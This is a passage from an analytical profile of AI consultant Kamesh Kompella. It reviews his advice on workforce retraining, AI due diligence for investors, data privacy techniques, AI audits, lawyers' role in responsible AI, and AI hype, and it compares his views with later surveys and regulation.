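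Kompella advised workers to keep learning, and his April 2020 article for *EContent* offered a "playbook" for doing so and adapting to change. In October 2019, he spoke to engineering students and young professionals about AI's effect on their jobs. In a January 2021 column, he told marketers that AI would give them powerful tactical tools, but that they would still have to think about the big picture and understand their customers.

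This is sensible advice for an individual, but there may not be enough work for everyone who follows it. If AI lets three marketers do the work of ten, seven may still lose their jobs even if all ten retrain, unless lower costs create enough new demand. The division between tactics and strategy has also become less reliable now that AI agents can plan and carry out long tasks. Ganesh Gopalan, who runs the Indian speech technology company Gnani.ai, was more direct about the risk to jobs in the Enterslice article. He said that GPT-3 or its successors could put content writers and traditional programmers out of work.

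Kompella also had a business interest in retraining. RPA2AI developed courses on machine learning, automation and ethical AI and worked with industry associations on teaching new skills. India Speakers Bureau lists him as an adviser to iDreamCareer, an Indian career guidance company. But he did some of his teaching for free, and in 2020 his firm was translating its material because he thought too much knowledge about AI was available only to English speakers.

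### Talks on AI and ethics

Kompella's TEDx talk, "Artificial Intelligence: Winners and Losers in the Brave New World", is dated October 2020. TEDx events are local conferences that volunteers organise under licence from TED. Kompella described the talk as a "laughathon" about what AI is not and how students, professionals and countries could prepare for it. AI wrote the second half, so that half can't be treated as Kompella's opinion without confirmation that he endorsed it.

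He was more serious in a January 2021 keynote on AI ethics. He was speaking to science and engineering professors on a course run by a college in Jammu and the All India Council for Technical Education, which regulates technical colleges. He told them that people were right to be excited about AI but should not ignore its ethics. Professors were a good audience for this because each could pass it on to hundreds of future engineers. The description of the talk does not cover what he wanted them to teach or whether he favoured new laws.

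India had no general AI law at the time, and NITI Aayog, a government policy institute, published principles for responsible AI the following month. The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the IT ministry issued in November 2025, still rely mainly on existing laws and encourage companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily. This approach depends heavily on engineers and managers recognising harmful systems before anyone complains, so the case for teaching them ethics remains strong.

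### India's AI policy

None of the 13 articles in the main list on Kompella's Thinkers360 profile is about Indian AI regulation or Indian models. The profile's latest entry predates the IndiaAI Mission and the governance guidelines.

The 2020 Analytics Insight profile comes closest to a statement on national policy. It says that RPA2AI worked with governments on AI policies meant to sustain business growth, encourage innovation, identify future skills and create jobs. The profile does not name the governments, so it is unclear whether India was among them. All four aims are economic, while Kompella's columns from the same period give much more weight to bias and privacy. Because the profile is a promotional description of his firm's services, it is a poor guide to how he would balance those concerns against growth.

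## Books, frameworks and advice for companies

Kompella gives companies more specific advice than he gives newspaper readers. He tells buyers and investors to find out what an AI product does before they pay for it, and he tells companies that already use AI to control its data and test its results. This advice appears in three books, a set of slides for investors and several articles for TechTarget. RPA2AI also sells research meant to help clients act on it.

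### Lists of vendors

RPA2AI has produced three market lists. RPA 50 (September 2018) covers vendors of robotic process automation (RPA). Capture50 (October 2018) covers software that extracts data from documents such as invoices. Enterprise Search 50 (February 2020) covers software that searches a company's own files. On Thinkers360, Kompella calls RPA 50 the industry's most comprehensive listing of RPA vendors to date, and describes Enterprise Search 50 as a framework for analysing search platforms and the AI they use.

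His descriptions do not explain how he chose the vendors or whether he tried their products. A list can still help a buyer who knows only two or three large suppliers find others. But it is not evidence that the products work, because a vendor can be included in a comprehensive list just for selling the right kind of software, and a more complete list is likely to include more weak products.

Some of Kompella's earlier research at Real Story Group had more evidence behind it. The firm's 2015 maps of the market for digital asset management, software that stores and organises images and video, used a survey of large companies. The maps showed how widely customers used each product, so readers could compare usage with customer satisfaction scores. Kompella warned that the usage figures were not formal market shares.

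Since August 2018 RPA2AI has also supported MLPerf, a project that measures how fast hardware and software can train and run AI models. Its standard tests allow fair comparisons, but a company cannot tell from these speed results whether a product will be useful to it.

### AI due diligence

Kompella's due diligence framework, dated March 2018, is a 25-point analysis of how effective an individual product's AI might be. He developed it because vendors were describing loosely related technologies as AI, and because the AI in many products was not central to what they did. His profile does not list the 25 points or explain how he weighs them.

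In *Due Diligence for Investments in AI*, a slide presentation to the CFA Society in Bangalore, Kompella (2020) said that investors had mature ways to examine subscription software but not AI. He gave typical valuations for start-ups, adapted from a venture capital firm's figures. A subscription software start-up with $100,000 in annual recurring revenue might be valued at $5 million, and an AI start-up with only paid trials at $10 million. This difference gives founders a strong reason to call their product AI.

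Kompella grouped his questions about a product into nine areas:

| Area | What the investor or buyer asks |
|---|---|
| Scope | Which features use machine learning, and what do they gain over other methods? |
| Data | Which datasets did the vendor use to build the models, and what must the customer supply? |
| Components | Which parts are the vendor's own, and which are third-party or open-source? |
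| Architecture | How do the parts of the product fit together? |
| Methods | Which machine learning methods does it use, and what research supports them? |
| Model performance | How does the vendor measure the model's results? |
| Improvement | Does the model keep learning, and how does the vendor monitor and retrain it? |
| Speed and scale | How long do training and everyday use take, and what do they cost? |
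| Privacy and explanation | How does the vendor protect data, and can the system give reasons for its recommendations? |

These questions would expose many weak products. A vendor that cannot name a feature that uses machine learning probably has little AI to sell. The question about measurement matters because a vendor can choose a flattering metric. If 1% of transactions are fraudulent, for example, software that approves every transaction is 99% accurate but catches no fraud.

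Kompella also recommended comparing products with published results on standard datasets. His example was a well-known image recognition model that classifies about 75% of pictures correctly on a standard test. Such results give investors a baseline, though a product may do worse on a customer's own pictures. He called AI due diligence a mixture of art and science, so two reviewers could ask the same questions and disagree about a product.

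None of the nine areas covers unfair results for particular groups, although Kompella was writing columns about bias at the time. An investor could work through every question and still buy a hiring product that rejects capable women. The omission also creates a financial risk, since the new owner may have to pay for lawsuits or repairs.

Investors may also accept weak AI. In Kompella's simplified example, a venture fund backs 15 start-ups; two succeed spectacularly, four do reasonably well and nine fail. He suggested that simple technology with a big enough market might still produce a company worth over $1 billion. A fund could therefore sensibly back a product that a company looking for reliable software should reject.

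### *Practical Artificial Intelligence*

Kompella's first book on AI, *Practical Artificial Intelligence* (Pelz-Sharpe and Kompella, 2019), is a 140-page guide in non-technical language for people who choose and run AI projects. His co-author, Alan Pelz-Sharpe, founded Deep Analysis, the analyst firm that Kompella advises. Kompella told Analytics Insight that AI intimidates many capable leaders who lack a technical background, even though they are in charge of their companies' AI projects.

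The book covers the main forms of AI, then how to build a strategy and run a project from start to finish. It mainly argues that AI projects need a different structure from ordinary IT projects and go "badly wrong" when they fail. Treating them differently makes sense because programmers can write down the rules for a payroll system in advance, but a team that trains a model on past data often cannot know how well it will work until they try it. The team also has to keep checking the model, because customers, prices and fraud tactics change.

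Pelz-Sharpe and Kompella also advise readers on when to avoid AI. One useful test, from Kompella's due diligence slides, is to ask what machine learning gains over other methods. Suppose a company receives 10,000 invoices a month, and simple rules sort 90% of them correctly while a model sorts 95%. The model prevents 500 errors a month. If each error costs $2 to fix, the company saves $1,000 a month, so a model that costs $3,000 a month to run is a bad purchase even though it is more accurate.

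The book also deals with managing algorithmic bias. Kompella lists a January 2019 course for members of AIIM, an information management association, that covered many of the same topics. Students learned to find uses for AI, plan a project, interpret a model's output, and choose tools and vendors. The course also included ethical and regulatory concerns.

In January 2021 Kompella discussed the book on a podcast with Mike Kavis, a cloud computing specialist. He called for constant human involvement and better governance, and stressed the need to identify suitable uses and have "realistic expectations".

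Constant human involvement is hard to achieve. An employee who spends 30 seconds reviewing each of 1,000 automated decisions a day would need more than eight hours, and so will be tempted to approve most of them without much thought. Kompella described a more practical arrangement in an October 2017 article on fake news, in which software picks out dubious claims and human fact-checkers investigate them. This reserves the fact-checkers' time for difficult cases, but they will not see false claims that the software misses.

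### Data governance and privacy

Kompella's main advice to companies on privacy appeared in TechTarget's *How AI governance and data privacy go hand in hand*. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, quoted his view that "data governance is at the core of AI governance". Data governance means the rules for who may collect, see and use a company's data. According to Monitaur's summary, Kompella thought companies could balance privacy with usefulness and offered four ideas for doing so, but the summary does not list them.

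TechTarget revised the article in June 2026 and retitled it. The new version, TechTarget's *Why AI governance and data privacy must be integrated*, also credits the editor Tom Walat, so Kompella may not have written every sentence. It calls data governance "part of the foundation" of AI governance, a slightly weaker claim, and describes five techniques instead of four:

- De-identification: a company removes names and other identifiers or replaces them with placeholders. Someone may still be able to identify people by combining the records with another dataset.
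- K-anonymity: a company makes details less exact, for instance by replacing ages with age ranges, until each person looks the same as at least k − 1 others. If k is 5, an outsider cannot tell which of at least five records belongs to a neighbour. But if all five people have the same illness, the outsider still learns the neighbour's diagnosis.
- Differential privacy: a company adds random noise so that results barely depend on any one person. In the standard definition, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, that is about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate results.
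- Federated learning: several organisations, such as hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their records. Each trains it on its own computers and sends back only the changes to the model, though these can also leak information.
- Synthetic data: a company tests or trains its systems on artificial records that imitate real ones. If the imitation is too close, it can reveal facts about real people.

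These techniques work best for statistics and for training models. They help less with an AI assistant that answers questions from company files, because a bank can't add noise to a customer's balance and still give the customer the right figure. The assistant may also show employees information they are not allowed to see. For example, an employee who can't open the salary file might ask the assistant what a colleague earns.

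To address this problem, TechTarget recommends rules for which files the assistant can search, who can ask it questions, what AI agents may do and which records a company keeps for later checks. Agents make these rules more important because they can change records as well as read them. In a 2026 survey by Omdia, which belongs to TechTarget's parent company, 33% of respondents named data privacy as a risk of AI agents and 32% named security weaknesses. The same access rules would reduce both risks.

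### AI audits

Companies also need to check whether people follow such rules. In TechTarget's *How to audit AI systems for transparency and compliance*, from around January 2025, Kompella recommended seven steps: define the audit's scope, gather documents, check the data, examine how the company built and deployed the system, study its effects on users, check that it complies with the law, and write a report with a plan for improvements.

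Kompella's advice on data includes asking whether the company had the right to train a model on it. He also tells auditors to look for variables that stand in for traits such as race or gender. A hiring model that isn't given applicants' gender may still penalise long career breaks, which are more common among women. He traces bias to design, deployment and error handling as well as training data, a fuller explanation than he gave in his 2020 column on speech recognition. The audit also covers fairness, which his due diligence slides left out.

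Kompella recommends audits before and after a company deploys an AI system, after something goes wrong, and during mergers. Insurers may also want an audit before they cover a risk. He advises AI vendors to audit their own products, since public agencies and private companies increasingly ask for audit reports before they buy. This fits his earlier prediction that buyers' demands would spread good practice even without a general law.

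Kompella overstated the law when he wrote that the European Union's AI Act makes audits "a nonoptional element". The Act requires assessments of high-risk systems, but it lets the makers of many of these systems, including hiring software, do the assessments themselves. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which he also cites, requires an independent auditor.

Kompella compares a company's internal AI auditors to the internal auditors in its finance department, who find problems and prepare the company for outside review. He wants the AI auditors to work with the technical, legal and business teams, but does not say who they should report to. This matters because an auditor who reports to the manager in charge of an AI system may hesitate to criticise it. Large companies often have their internal financial auditors report to a committee of the board to avoid the same problem.

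### Lawyers and responsible AI

Kompella thinks lawyers are central to getting companies to act on ethical principles. On TechTarget's *Targeting AI* podcast, he said that to put AI ethics and responsible AI into practice, "You have to move them through lawyers."

The argument is plausible because lawyers write the documents that bind companies. A company can use a contract to require its software supplier to test the product on different groups, hand over the results and pay for any harm from defects, which a principle that AI should be fair does not give it the power to do. Lawyers also advise on whether a product is legal before it goes on sale.

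But lawyers work for their clients, and a supplier's lawyer may try to limit what the supplier has to pay when its product harms someone. Lawyers also often see a system only after engineers have chosen its data and design, when changes cost more. Kompella called lawyers "a big part of that equation", which leaves room for engineers and managers, but did not explain how the three groups should divide the work.

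Kompella and James Cooper, his co-author on the article on China, were on the podcast to discuss their book, *A Short & Happy Guide to Artificial Intelligence for Lawyers* (Cooper and Kompella, 2024). The book explains the basic ideas of AI, its effects on fields such as criminal, employment and intellectual property law, and its ethics and regulation. It is for judges, paralegals and law students as well as practising lawyers, and is mainly a digest of other people's work, drawn from hundreds of articles, reports and corporate manuals.

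Lawyers had already shown they needed the help. One had filed a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented, and the British law firm Hill Dickinson had asked staff not to use such tools. Kompella said law schools were not teaching students about AI, and Cooper wanted schools to start in the first year. Cooper also thought AI could bring legal services to rural areas that have few lawyers. People there would struggle to spot an invented case, so they would depend heavily on a lawyer or a reliable tool to check the answer.

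### *AI Governance and Regulation*

*A Short & Happy Guide to AI Governance and Regulation* (Kompella and Cooper, 2025), the pair's second book, covers industry debates and standards, national and international laws and policies, and the institutions that are emerging to govern AI. West Academic Publishing, which also published their earlier guide for lawyers, released it in November 2025. Cooper's law school held a launch in January 2026 with a panel of lawyers and academics from countries including Brazil, Japan and Switzerland (California Western School of Law, 2026).

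The publisher's description is more forceful than Kompella was in 2023, when he cautiously welcomed the non-binding AI Bill of Rights. It says "Non-regulation is not a plan," calls enforceable guardrails essential and urges countries to pass "real legislation" before people use AI in dangerous or unethical ways.

This may show that he had come to favour binding laws more strongly, but publishers write such descriptions to sell books. The description also leaves out the hard choices, such as which systems a law should cover, who should enforce it and what the penalties should be.

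### Hype and business results

Kompella's warnings about hype mostly concern how people sell and use AI. In 2018 he objected to products that contained little real AI. That August, in an introductory article listed by Document Media, he complained that people often lost sight of "simple practicalities" amid the excitement. In "Why Your AI Approach Is Wrong", published in March 2019, he still described the technology as impressive and expected it to transform almost every part of information management.

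His 2020 slides for investors took the same position. He joked that companies call their product AI when they are raising money, machine learning when they are hiring, and regression, a much older statistical method, when they are building it. But another slide had the heading "Hype but genuine progress". His comments on GPT-3 later that year were similarly mixed.

Generative AI has made some of Kompella's early advice less useful. A start-up can now add a powerful language model to its product in an afternoon by paying another company for access. The product then does contain AI, but any competitor can buy the same model. Kompella's question about which components a vendor built itself is a better test of such a product than asking whether it contains AI. His slides also treated proprietary data as an AI start-up's main protection against competitors, which still makes sense when many start-ups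 use the same models.

The 2026 TechTarget article assumes that AI agents can do useful work and focuses on the damage they could do with too much access. This concern is separate from hype. A company should worry about an agent that can't do its job, but a capable agent can expose more data if the company gives it the wrong permissions.

Recent surveys support Kompella's call for realistic expectations. Info-Tech Research Group, another firm that sells technology advice, reports that 88% of organisations use AI in at least one part of their business but two-thirds are still running trials, according to HCAMag's *AI agents need governance built for workforce that never sleeps*. Info-Tech also cites 2025 research by the consulting firm McKinsey, in which 51% of organisations that use AI had experienced at least one negative consequence, most often inaccuracy. These figures don't measure financial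 returns, but a company that is still running trials is unlikely to have earned much from AI yet.

Many companies are still running trials even though capable models are now easy to buy, so weak or mislabelled products are probably not the main cause of the delay. This fits Kompella's 2020 observation that technology was improving faster than organisations' ability to use it.

Info-Tech blames the delay on weak governance. If that is right, the business case for the controls Kompella recommends is stronger. In a survey by the software company Informatica, 76% of leaders at organisations that had adopted agents said governance had not kept up with employees' use of AI. But these figures do not prove that better governance would speed up adoption or raise profits. Companies that have used AI widely for years have had more time to write rules for it, so good governance may be partly a result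 of their success.
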